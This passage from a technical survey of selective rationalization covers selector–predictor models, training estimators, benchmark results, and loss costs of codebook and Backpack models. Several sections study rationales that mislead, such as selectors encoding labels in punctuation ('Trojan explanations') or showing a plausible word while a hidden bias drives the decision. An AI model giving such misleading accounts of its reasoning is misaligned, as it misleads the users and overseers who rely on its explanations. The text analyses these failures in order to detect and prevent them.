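The selector reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask z, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor receives only the selected words and outputs a rating between 0 and 1. Nobody marks the right words in the training data, so both networks have to learn from the reviews and their ratings. For a review with true rating y, the cost of a mask is

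cost(z) = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the selection switches on or off, so it favours phrases over scattered words.

The beer review has about 60 words and gives five stars for looks, so y = 1. The penalty weights below, λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, are in the range that Lei and colleagues used, but the predictions are invented.

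| Selected words | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Switching penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| "pleasant", "brilliant" | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0130 |
| "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0055 |
| whole review | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0180 | 0 | 0.0184 |

The six-word phrase has the lowest total of prediction error and penalties. Its two penalties add up to 0.0030, the same as for the two separate words, because each separate word switches the selection on and off again. The whole review gives the best prediction, but its length penalty is far larger than the remaining error.

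Reviewers who like a beer's looks also tend to like its smell, so a selector could predict one rating from words about the other. To limit this, Lei and colleagues trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect, chosen because their ratings for different aspects were less correlated. They tested the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked which aspect each sentence described. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect.

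| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

All three methods selected 13 or 14 per cent of the text for appearance and 7 per cent for the other aspects. The test is fairly lenient, since any word in the right sentence, even "the", counts as correct.

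### Learning from sampled selections

Ordinary gradients can train the predictor but not the selector, because the selector's mask is sampled. If the probability of selecting "ruby" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, the sampled mask usually stays the same, and so does the loss. The expected loss does change smoothly, but computing it exactly requires summing over every possible mask, and a 60-word review has 2⁶⁰ of them, about a billion billion.

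Lei and colleagues used a score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE. If θ stands for the selector's parameters, the gradient of the expected cost is

Σ_z cost(z) · ∂p(z)/∂θ = average over sampled masks of [cost(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ].

The two sides are equal because the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p. We can estimate the right side from a few sampled masks and their losses, without differentiating through the yes-or-no choice.

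The estimate is correct on average, but single samples can be far off. Suppose the selector includes a word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.01 with the word and 0.02 without it. Raising the probability lowers the expected loss, whose true gradient is −0.01. The estimate is 0.02 when the sample includes the word and −0.04 when it doesn't. These average to −0.01, but half of the samples have the wrong sign. The problem gets worse with 60 words, because a single loss is the only feedback on all 60 decisions.

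A standard remedy is to subtract a typical loss, called a baseline, before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.015, both samples in the example give −0.01. A baseline helps less in practice. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) trained models with and without a moving-average baseline, using five random starting points for each setup. On hotel reviews, F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 without the baseline and from 0.34 to 0.64 with it.

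### A random value that can be exactly zero

Codebook models get around a similar obstacle with the straight-through estimator, which is biased. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) wanted an unbiased alternative to REINFORCE. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, they replace the yes-or-no choice for each word with a random number between 0 and 1 that is often exactly 0 or 1, then multiply the word's vector by this number.

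For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a probability curve called the Kumaraswamy distribution. The model then draws u evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a),

t = l + (r − l)k,

h = min(1, max(0, t)).

The first step turns u into a number k between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range slightly, for example to run from l = −0.1 to r = 1.1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, draws of u = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give h = 0, 0.575 and 1. Bastings and colleagues call the result the HardKuma distribution.

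All the randomness is in u, which doesn't depend on the selector. For a fixed u, h changes smoothly with a and b unless it has been cut off at 0 or 1, so ordinary gradients reach the selector. With a = b = 0.5, about 64 per cent of draws fall strictly between 0 and 1 and provide a gradient.

The probability that h is zero also has an exact formula. It is 0.16 in this example, so the word adds 0.84 to the expected number of selected words. Bastings and colleagues can therefore set a target, such as 10 per cent of the text, and let training adjust the penalty weight until the model meets it. Lei and colleagues had to find suitable weights by trial and error.

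On the beer reviews, HardKuma raised the precision for palate from 80.2 to 89.8 per cent with selections of the same length. On film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, it classified 45.8 per cent correctly using about 40 per cent of the text. A model trained with REINFORCE classified 42.2 per cent correctly, and a model given the full text classified 47.4 per cent correctly.

At test time the model no longer draws random numbers, but a word can still get a value such as 0.575 if a value between zero and one is the most likely outcome. The predictor then receives a scaled-down version of the word's vector, because only a value of exactly zero hides the word.

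### Selection without randomness

Guerreiro and Martins remove the sampling from training as well. Their selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and an optimisation step finds the values zᵢ between 0 and 1 that maximise

Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ², subject to Σ zᵢ ≤ B.

The budget B caps the number of words selected, and a positive r favours selecting neighbouring words. The squared term makes the solution respond smoothly to the scores. If four words score 2, 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5, with B = 2 and r = 0, the solution is (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0). Without the squared term it would be (1, 1, 0, 0), and a small change in the scores would leave it unchanged, so the selector would get no gradient. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins in effect multiply the scores by 1,000, which gives (1, 1, 0, 0) in this example.

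They compared the methods on four classification tasks with small recurrent networks. The figures are F1 scores averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Film sentences (SST) | News topics (AgNews) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| REINFORCE, highest-scoring words | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| HardKuma | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
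| Sparse attention | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

(HardKuma's averages for AgNews and IMDB lie outside the ranges printed beside them, so they may contain an error.)

SPECTRA kept at most 15 per cent of each hotel review and 20 per cent of the other texts. Sparse attention, which gives most words a weight of exactly zero, predicts about as well and is also deterministic, but it offers no direct control over how much text the model keeps. In one variant that favours neighbouring words, the average share kept of a sentence from a film review ranged from 14 to 100 per cent across training runs.

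SPECTRA's budget prevents this but makes training slower. A pass through the IMDB data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for the other methods. SPECTRA's selections overlapped more with human annotations than HardKuma's did on beer reviews (0.61 against 0.37) but less on hotel reviews (0.37 against 0.52). HardKuma's beer score ranged from 0 to 0.90 because some runs ended up selecting nothing.

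*Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) adapts SPECTRA by building the selection into a layer derived from models of associative memory. The version that favours neighbouring words scored 0.81, 0.93 and 0.90 on the first three tasks, and its selections had an overlap of 0.63 with human annotations on beer reviews. The differences from SPECTRA's results are within the variation between training runs.

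The predictor in Santos and colleagues' model receives a single vector that combines the vectors of the selected words, rather than a masked text. If those vectors come from a network that has already read the whole text, the vector for a selected word such as "color" may also contain information about words that the selector left out. The selection then wouldn't prove that the prediction relied only on the selected words. Santos and colleagues mention both word embeddings and encoder vectors, so it isn't clear whether their model hides the unselected words completely.

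### Training the parts one at a time

Even with good gradients, the selector and predictor depend on each other. The predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes to it, and the selector gets useful feedback only from a predictor that already works. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and has a small rationale model learn from a larger one. This improved the small model's predictions on film reviews and images.

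Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, the support model, on the full texts, and use it to score how important each word is.
2. Cut each text down to its most important part.
3. Train a second, independent classifier on the shortened texts only, and use it for all predictions.

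The scores come either from the support model's attention weights or from gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each word. The scores don't have to explain the support model correctly, because that model doesn't make the final predictions.

The second step can keep the k highest-scoring words or the k consecutive words with the highest total score. Suppose a sentence reads "the plot was dull but wonderfully acted", with scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.05, 0.33, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.20. For k = 2, the first rule keeps "dull" and "wonderfully", and the second keeps "wonderfully acted". The consecutive words read better but omit the criticism.

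Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets, using BERT, a transformer from 2018, or one of its variants for every network. In Evidence Inference, the model reads the abstract of a medical trial and decides how a treatment affected an outcome. In MultiRC, it judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is true. The last three columns give F1 scores, with the best variant of each method:

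| Dataset | Average words | Share kept | Full text | Joint training with REINFORCE | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST) | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics (AgNews) | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Full film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH beats joint training on four of the five datasets and varies less between runs. On film sentences, the jointly trained model scored from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on the random starting point, while the FRESH variant with attention scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Joint training also needed a search over 20 settings of its penalty weights, and FRESH has no such weights. The comparison slightly favours FRESH because it uses the best result from four FRESH variants but from only two joint-training variants.

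HardKuma did much worse in the same experiment, scoring 0.60 on film sentences, but Jain and colleagues used its original settings without tuning them. Guerreiro and Martins later tuned it carefully and got 0.80 with much smaller networks. The low score is therefore weak evidence against HardKuma, though it shows how sensitive the method is to its settings.

### The accuracy cost

FRESH loses 9 points of F1 on film sentences, 5 on Evidence Inference, 3 on news and 1 on each of the other two. The loss seems to be smaller when a text repeats its evidence more often. A fifth of a 17-word sentence is three or four words, which may not include both a "not" and the word it negates. Thirty per cent of a full film review is more than 200 words, usually enough to make the reviewer's opinion clear several times.

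Guerreiro and Martins varied how much of the text SPECTRA could select, with one training run per setting. On film sentences, its F1 fell from 0.80 with 10 per cent of the text to 0.73 with 5 per cent and 0.58 with 2 per cent. On IMDB's much longer reviews, F1 was 0.89 even with 2 per cent.

The nine-point loss is large enough to cancel out BERT's advantage over a weaker model. On the same film sentences, FRESH scored 0.81 with BERT and a fifth of the text, while Guerreiro and Martins' small recurrent network scored 0.83 with the full text.

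Cutting text sometimes does no harm or even helps, because it removes distracting material. SPECTRA scored 4 points higher than the full-text model on hotel reviews, though that test set has only 200 reviews. Lei and colleagues also used rationales to search a technical forum for similar questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, four versions of their model scored between 52.6 and 55.6, and the full question body scored 53.0. The title alone scored 60.0, so the selector identified the essentials less well than the person who wrote the title.

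### Could people predict from the same words?

For 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC questions, Jain and colleagues also had three people choose a label from the rationale alone and rate from 1 to 5 how easy the rationale was to read. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the majority chose the correct label, with the average readability rating in brackets.

| Source of the rationale | Film reviews | MultiRC |
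|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 99 (3.8) | 87 (4.2) |
| Random unbroken passage | 84 (3.8) | 65 (3.5) |
| Joint training, unbroken | 88 (4.2) | 57 (3.6) |
| FRESH, unbroken | 92 (3.9) | 69 (3.7) |
| FRESH, separate words | 87 (3.6) | 65 (2.5) |

People could label 84 per cent of the film reviews correctly from a random passage, so FRESH's selection added only 8 points. On MultiRC it added 4. With 100 texts per task, the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. People found unbroken passages easier to read, particularly on MultiRC. These results concern plausibility and would be the same if the predictor ignored half the words in the rationale.

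### What the architecture guarantees

The predictor can use only the rationale, the words the model selected. Changing any other word therefore can't change the prediction unless it changes the selection, however complex the predictor is. This holds only if the model removes the unselected words before any layer of the predictor mixes information between positions.

The rationale limits the predictor to the selected words, but the predictor may use any part of them. For example, a predictor that receives "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" may rely on "pleasant" and ignore the rest. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) claims more than this when it states that the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

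The guarantee also holds only for a fixed selection. The selector reads the whole review, so changing a word outside the rationale can change which words it selects, and therefore the rating. The choice of words can also carry a hidden signal about the answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't readily explain why the model selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it.

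## Does the selected text explain the prediction?

Suppose the selector reads a whole beer review, then passes on a single full stop if the review is positive and a single comma if it is negative. The predictor soon learns what each mark stands for and predicts accurately. It uses only the selected text, so the architecture's guarantee holds, but the rationale "." doesn't show a reader what in the review led to the prediction.

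Lei and colleagues wanted rationales to be short and sufficient for the prediction, and they assumed that a short selection would be interpretable. A full stop can meet both requirements, and it can score better on their objective than a meaningful phrase. With the penalty weights from the earlier beer example, selecting one full stop in the middle of the text adds a penalty of 0.0015, half the penalty for "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Because the selector has read the whole review, the prediction error can be as low as it was with the full text, 0.0004. The total is then 0.0019, compared with 0.0055 for the phrase.

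The punctuation example comes from Mo Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, who call the problem degeneration. In another version, the selector passes on the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. Their experiments produced milder cases, such as a model that selected ". looks", "no" and "no" for a beer that "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". Yu and colleagues expect such codes to be less likely when the model predicts a graded rating, as in Lei and colleagues' work, because grades give the selector more feedback than a choice between two classes.

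### Trojan explanations

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect. The selector might encode the class in the positions of the selected words, or in the number of commas or capital letters. It could also show evidence for every class but one, so that the predictor chooses the remaining class whenever it sees no evidence.

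To check whether real models leave room for this, they discarded the words of each rationale and kept only the pattern of selected and unselected positions. They then trained a small network to predict the rationale model's decision from this pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Dataset | Even guessing | REINFORCE | HardKuma | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
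| News topics (AgNews) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Jacovi and Goldberg say this doesn't prove that the predictors use the pattern. The result could also have other explanations. Reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places, and if a model chooses one class more often than the others, always naming that class is more accurate than guessing each class equally often. A more direct test would put neutral words in the selected positions and check whether the predictor still gives the same answer.

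FRESH trains its selector separately, so the selector isn't rewarded for developing a code, and on three of the four datasets the pattern reveals less about FRESH's decisions than about the jointly trained model's. But the second classifier can still learn patterns from the shortened texts if the support model's importance scores form different patterns for different classes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a selector is a neutral summariser only if it has no access to the task, and they knew of no model that met this condition.

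### When the selector makes the decision

A rationale can also mislead when its words look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model that classifies this film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector judged the review negative because of the word "Iran", and changing it to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But the selector learned to imitate people's rationales, and people avoid giving a country as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead.

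Suppose "disappointed" occurs in 60 negative reviews and in 40 positive ones, mostly as "not disappointed", so the word alone is weak evidence of a negative review. If the selector passes it on only in the 60 reviews it has already classified as negative, the word becomes a perfect sign of a negative review, and the predictor can rely on it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. The selector effectively determines the label, and the rationale does not show why.

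*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes how to turn any opaque classifier into a rationale model. One network labels the text, another selects words to match that label, and a new selector learns to imitate the two together. The result looks like an ordinary rationale model but is no easier to interpret than the original classifier.

### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, which they call predict-select-verify:

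1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector looks for a part of the text that supports this decision.
3. The same predictor classifies that part alone, and the selection counts only if the class is the same.

They use BERT as the predictor and fine-tune it on both full texts and texts with randomly chosen words hidden, so it can handle both. The prediction always comes from the full text, so the selector can't influence it and accuracy doesn't suffer. They conclude that Trojan explanations and dominant selectors are impossible in this design.

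This is true of the selector's influence, but the reader can still be misled. Suppose the predictor calls the film review negative because of "Iran", and would also classify "disappointed" alone as negative. "Disappointed" then passes the check, and the reader doesn't see that "Iran" caused the prediction. Even a full stop can pass, because a predictor with two classes has to assign a lone full stop to one of them, and the full stop then "supports" every prediction of that class. The design also no longer guarantees that unselected words had no effect. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the selection is enough for the same decision, not that it contains all the evidence.

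They recognise that many selections would pass and suggest choosing one by contrast. The user names another class and a part of the text that supports it, and a search finds the shortest addition to that part that restores the original prediction. In one example, the model wrongly classified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology, but classified it correctly without the headline. Adding just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought the error back. Selecting by contrast is more informative because it identifies words that change the model's answer, but the only evidence is a few chosen examples.

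### How a poor selection locks itself in

A rationale model can also settle on bad evidence without any code. Mo Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call the problem interlocking. In their example, a text has two sentences, and sentence 1 is the better evidence. The loss depends on which sentence the selector picks and which one the predictor has learned from:

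| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If training starts with both the selector and the predictor on sentence 2, the loss is 2. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The loss falls to 1 only if both change together.

Gradual change doesn't help either. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability π, the loss is 20 − 19π with one predictor and 2 + 8π with the other. With the better predictor at each point, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. A selector that starts at π = 0.5 therefore moves towards the worse sentence. Yu and colleagues prove that when the predictor is the best one for the current selection, the loss is always concave and can have local minima at both ends.

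Soft attention gives every sentence some weight. It avoids the trap under certain assumptions, but it doesn't exclude any text. A2R combines soft attention with selection by training two predictors. One receives the selected text, and the other receives the whole text weighted by the selector's attention. The selector learns from the second predictor, and an extra loss term keeps the two predictors' outputs similar. After training, A2R uses only the first predictor.

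To provoke interlocking, the team added a comma or full stop to the start of each beer review's first sentence, so that the punctuation matched the label in a chosen share of reviews. The task was to predict the palate rating. The evidence people marked was in the first sentence in only 0.2 per cent of the test reviews. In the table, overlap is the F1 score, in per cent, between the selected words and the words people marked.

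| Mark agrees with label | Model | Accuracy (%) | Picks first sentence (%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Standard | 83.9 | 24.3 | 47.3 |
| 70% | A2R | 83.5 | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| 80% | Standard | 82.0 | 100.0 | 0.6 |
| 80% | A2R | 83.6 | 29.6 | 43.5 |

In the last two rows, accuracy differs by less than two points even though the standard model always picks the wrong sentence, so the problem would be hard to detect from accuracy alone.

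On unaltered reviews, A2R raised the overlap from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but made no real difference for appearance. When the team first trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data, A2R also failed on palate. It still failed when attention alone guided the selector, so the team suspects the gradients had become too small. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) also points out that A2R isn't guaranteed to escape interlocking and has an extra setting to tune.

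Separate training, as in FRESH, is another way to avoid interlocking. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) does this with a genetic search and reports better results than several competing methods on one artificial and one real benchmark.

### Checking the words left out

If the selector passes on only a full stop, all the real evidence stays in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues' 2019 method uses this to detect codes. A second predictor tries to predict the label from the unselected words, and the selector pays a penalty of

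max(0, L_selected − L_unselected + m),

where the two L's are the predictors' losses and m is a margin. With m = 0.4, suppose the full-stop code gives a loss of 0.1 on the selected text and 0.3 on the rest. The penalty is 0.2. If the selector takes the evidence instead, the second predictor has to guess between two classes, its loss rises to 0.69, and the penalty disappears.

The team tested this with a selector that first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to select words, which makes codes especially easy to form. On single-aspect beer reviews, the predictor was 87.0 per cent accurate using the selected words, but a separate classifier was 85.8 per cent accurate using the unselected words, so the selection had left out nearly all the evidence. With the penalty, these figures were 85.3 and 73.6 per cent. For the original design of Lei and colleagues, the penalty lowered accuracy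 on the unselected words only from 74.6 to 73.2 per cent.

With the new method, people were also less often able to guess the sentiment from the leftover text. They were correct in 58.0 per cent of cases, compared with 63.5 per cent for the original method. Still, 73.6 per cent is far above chance, partly because the selections averaged only eight words.

This penalty also works against the dominant selector. If "Iran" predicts a negative label, leaving it out of the rationale helps the second predictor, so the penalty pushes the selector to include it. But the penalty only ensures that the rationale contains the evidence. A selector could include both the evidence and a full stop, and the predictor could still rely on the full stop.

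We can also measure how much evidence a rationale misses by removing it and seeing how far the predicted class's probability falls. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) found a drop of 19 percentage points for Lei and colleagues' design on film reviews, and 53 points for their own model, which compares texts with stored examples. However, the measure favours their model, because they find its important words by removing words one at a time and looking for the largest effect.

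### Making selectors compete

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses competition between selectors to prevent codes. Its method, CAR, selects evidence for each class separately. For the positive class, one selector picks words from positive reviews, and another picks words from negative reviews that could pass as evidence for a positive one. A third network is trained to identify which selector picked the words.

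The first selector does best with words that are much more common in its own class. If "delicious" occurs in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones, the rival can select it in at most 5 per cent of its reviews, so the word remains a reliable sign of a positive review. A full stop is useless to the first selector because negative reviews have full stops too, and the rival can select them. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which word order doesn't matter and words occur independently of one another.

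CAR can also show evidence on both sides. It selected "frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as positive evidence and "really light body like water" as negative evidence from a positive review of a beer's appearance. Its selections overlapped with human marks more than those of Lei and colleagues' design did for appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but much less for smell (40.1 against 57.3). Chang and colleagues suggest that people often marked both praise and criticism of the smell, while CAR selects only one side at a time.

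### Evidence that holds across environments

Some misleading evidence is already in the data. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, look for rationales whose relation to the label stays the same across environments, such as different sources of reviews. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021), which applies the method to toxic language, states the condition as

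H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z).

Here H measures the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, Z is the rationale, and E is the environment. Once the model has the rationale, knowing the environment shouldn't improve the prediction.

The method trains two predictors, only one of which is given the environment, and penalises the selector for any gap in performance between them. If 80 per cent of reviews mentioning a bottle are positive on one website and only 40 per cent on another, knowing the website improves predictions based on "bottle", so the selector is penalised for picking that word. If 90 per cent of reviews with "delicious" are positive on both sites, knowing the website doesn't help, so there is no penalty for picking "delicious".

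The method requires environments in which the misleading correlations differ. It also doesn't rule out the full-stop code, which the selector can apply the same way in every environment. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) addresses this kind of risk, where misleading correlations arise even from clean data. A full stop may be unrelated to the label in the original reviews, but the predictor learns from the selected text, where the selector can make a full stop a perfect sign of the label.

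### Why pretrained transformers select worse

A stronger language model can select worse evidence. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced the small recurrent networks in several rationale models with BERT. In the standard design, the overlap with the words people had marked as evidence about smell fell from 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network to 32.0 with BERT. In 48 per cent of the test texts, the BERT version predicted correctly although it selected at most a fifth of the marked words and at least 30 per cent of its selection was punctuation, prepositions and similar words.

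They attribute this to the way transformers mix information between tokens. After many layers, the vectors for different tokens in a text become similar, which makes them harder for the selector to distinguish. They measure how much the vectors differ by summing the variance of each coordinate across the tokens. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a sum of 1, while (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) give 0.04. In BERT and two related models, the sum is much smaller after the last layer than after the middle layers. But the sum also depends on the vectors' lengths, so part of the drop could reflect shorter vectors.

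Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven of BERT's 12 layers to select the rationale and the last five to make the prediction. Two of the first seven layers discard irrelevant words step by step. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, which discourages it from adapting to a poor selection. The table compares BERT-based models that select about 10 per cent of a beer review. CR, an earlier method, selects words by their estimated causal effect.

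| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard selector and predictor | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Invariant Rationalization | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| CR | 39.0 | 49.1 | 38.1 |
| PLMR without full-text training | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the gain remains without the full-text training, so it seems to come mainly from selecting in the middle layers and discarding words early. But, as with Santos and colleagues' model, it isn't clear whether PLMR completely hides the discarded words from the layers that make the prediction.

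When PLMR selects about 20 per cent of the text, the overlap reaches 89.0 for appearance, 81.9 for smell and 55.8 for palate. The best recurrent model in the same comparison scored 82.6, 72.8 and 50.5. Larger pretrained models made little difference. ELECTRA-large had the highest score for appearance, 89.3, and BERT-large scored slightly lower than the smaller BERT. Yuan and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

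### What overlap with human evidence measures

These scores depend heavily on how much text the model selects. People marked about 18 per cent of each review as being about appearance, so even a perfect selection of 10 per cent would score only about 71. Yuan and colleagues report a score of 70.0 for PLMR on appearance at this length in their comparison with recurrent models, which is higher than the 56.8 in the table. They don't explain the difference, so scores from the two comparisons shouldn't be mixed.

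Scores also depend on the task. The beer annotations mark whole sentences by topic, and Yu and colleagues noted in 2019 that a selector can often find the right sentence from its topic words alone. A score of 89 therefore mostly shows that the model can find the sentence about appearance. On film reviews, where people marked short phrases, A2R scored only 34.9, which was still the best result in its comparison.

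*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) observes that work on rationales focuses on what people can interpret, while other explanation methods are often judged by mathematical measures of faithfulness. Overlap measures plausibility, because it compares the selected words with words people marked and doesn't involve the predictor. In the Iran example, "disappointed" would probably match the human marks, while "Iran", the real reason for the prediction, would count as a mistake. Rewarding overlap would encourage the model to hide its bias. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this an ethical problem, because users want to understand the decision, and a plausible rationale may instead persuade them that a wrong decision was reasonable.

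Overlap can also be low when a rationale gives useful information about a bad model. In the punctuation experiment, the standard model's overlap was 0.6, yet its rationales correctly showed that every palate prediction came from the first sentence. A developer could have used those rationales to find the fault.

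## How much predictive performance do the constraints cost?

In rationale models, the constraint reduces accuracy on a classification task. For models that generate text, researchers usually compare the constrained model's loss with an ordinary model's, and the result depends heavily on which ordinary model they choose. The table gives the main comparisons, with perplexity in brackets. A positive difference means the constrained model predicts worse.

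| Constrained model | Test text | Its loss | Ordinary model's loss | Difference (nats) | What the two models share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | Wikipedia | 2.74 (15.5) | 2.41 (11.1) | +0.33 | starting network (410M parameters), training text |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 64 | Wikipedia | 2.55 (12.8) | 2.41 (11.1) | +0.14 | same |
| Codebooks on MLP blocks, k = 100 | Wikipedia | 3.03 (20.7) | 2.41 (11.1) | +0.62 | same |
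| Grouped codebooks on MLP blocks, 16 × 64 codes | Wikipedia | 2.57 (13.1) | 2.41 (11.1) | +0.16 | same |
| Codebooks on heads, k = 8 | children's stories | 1.66 (5.3) | 1.57 (4.8) | +0.09 | starting network (21M), training text |
| Codebooks on MLP block, k = 100 | children's stories | 1.57 (4.8) | 1.57 (4.8) | 0.00 | same |
| Backpack, 170M | web text | 3.00 (20.1) | 3.01 (20.2) | −0.005 | inner transformer (124M), training text and steps |
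| TopK, 24 layers, width 2,048 | educational web text | 2.45 (11.6) | 2.23 (9.3) | +0.22 | width, depth, training text and steps |
| ParityTransformer, 1.3B | educational web text | 2.81 (16.6) | 2.83 (16.9) | −0.02 | size and text, but not the amount of training |

### Codebooks and the gain from a larger model

With eight codes per head, the 410-million-parameter model predicts about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned on the same articles to a loss of 2.72. The bottleneck therefore cancels the gain from making the model 2.6 times as large, even though the codes add more than 200 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues interpreted the codes of this larger model and used them for steering.

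With 64 codes per head, the loss is about halfway between those of the two ordinary models. If loss decreases steadily with the logarithm of model size, an ordinary model with roughly 270 million parameters would have the same loss. None of the Wikipedia models in the comparison restricts both the heads and the MLP blocks. Restricting both would presumably hurt predictive performance more, as it did on the artificial number sequences.

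On the children's stories, whether codebooks appear to improve the loss depends on the baseline. The pretrained story model had a loss of 1.82. Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned it without codebooks, in case they had prepared the text slightly differently, and its loss fell to 1.57, which is the fairer baseline. With codebooks on the attention heads, the loss was 1.66, better than the pretrained model but 0.09 nats worse than the fine-tuned one. Codebooks on the MLP block did not raise the loss above the fine-tuned baseline. Their remark that codebook models can be "close to or better than the original models" therefore holds for the stories, but only the "close to" part holds for Wikipedia. The smaller loss increase on the stories could be because the story model has a single layer, while the Wikipedia model has codebooks in all 24, or because the stories are much simpler text.

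Codebooks also take time to search. Tamkin and colleagues report that codebooks are much more efficient than a direct implementation with two large matrix multiplications, because the search for the most similar codes is fast and only a small number of codes are active.

### A Backpack is larger than the transformer it matches

Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a transformer the same size as the one inside it, so the Backpack has about a third more parameters. Nearly all of the extra parameters produce sense vectors. They call this a tax for the interface that the sense vectors provide.

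LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Each cell gives the Backpack's result first and the transformer's second.

| Test | 40M and 30M parameters | 100M and 70M | 170M and 124M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, perplexity | 31.5 / 34.4 | 23.5 / 24.5 | 20.1 / 20.2 |
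| LAMBADA, perplexity | 110 / 201 | 42.7 / 58.8 | 26.5 / 32.7 |
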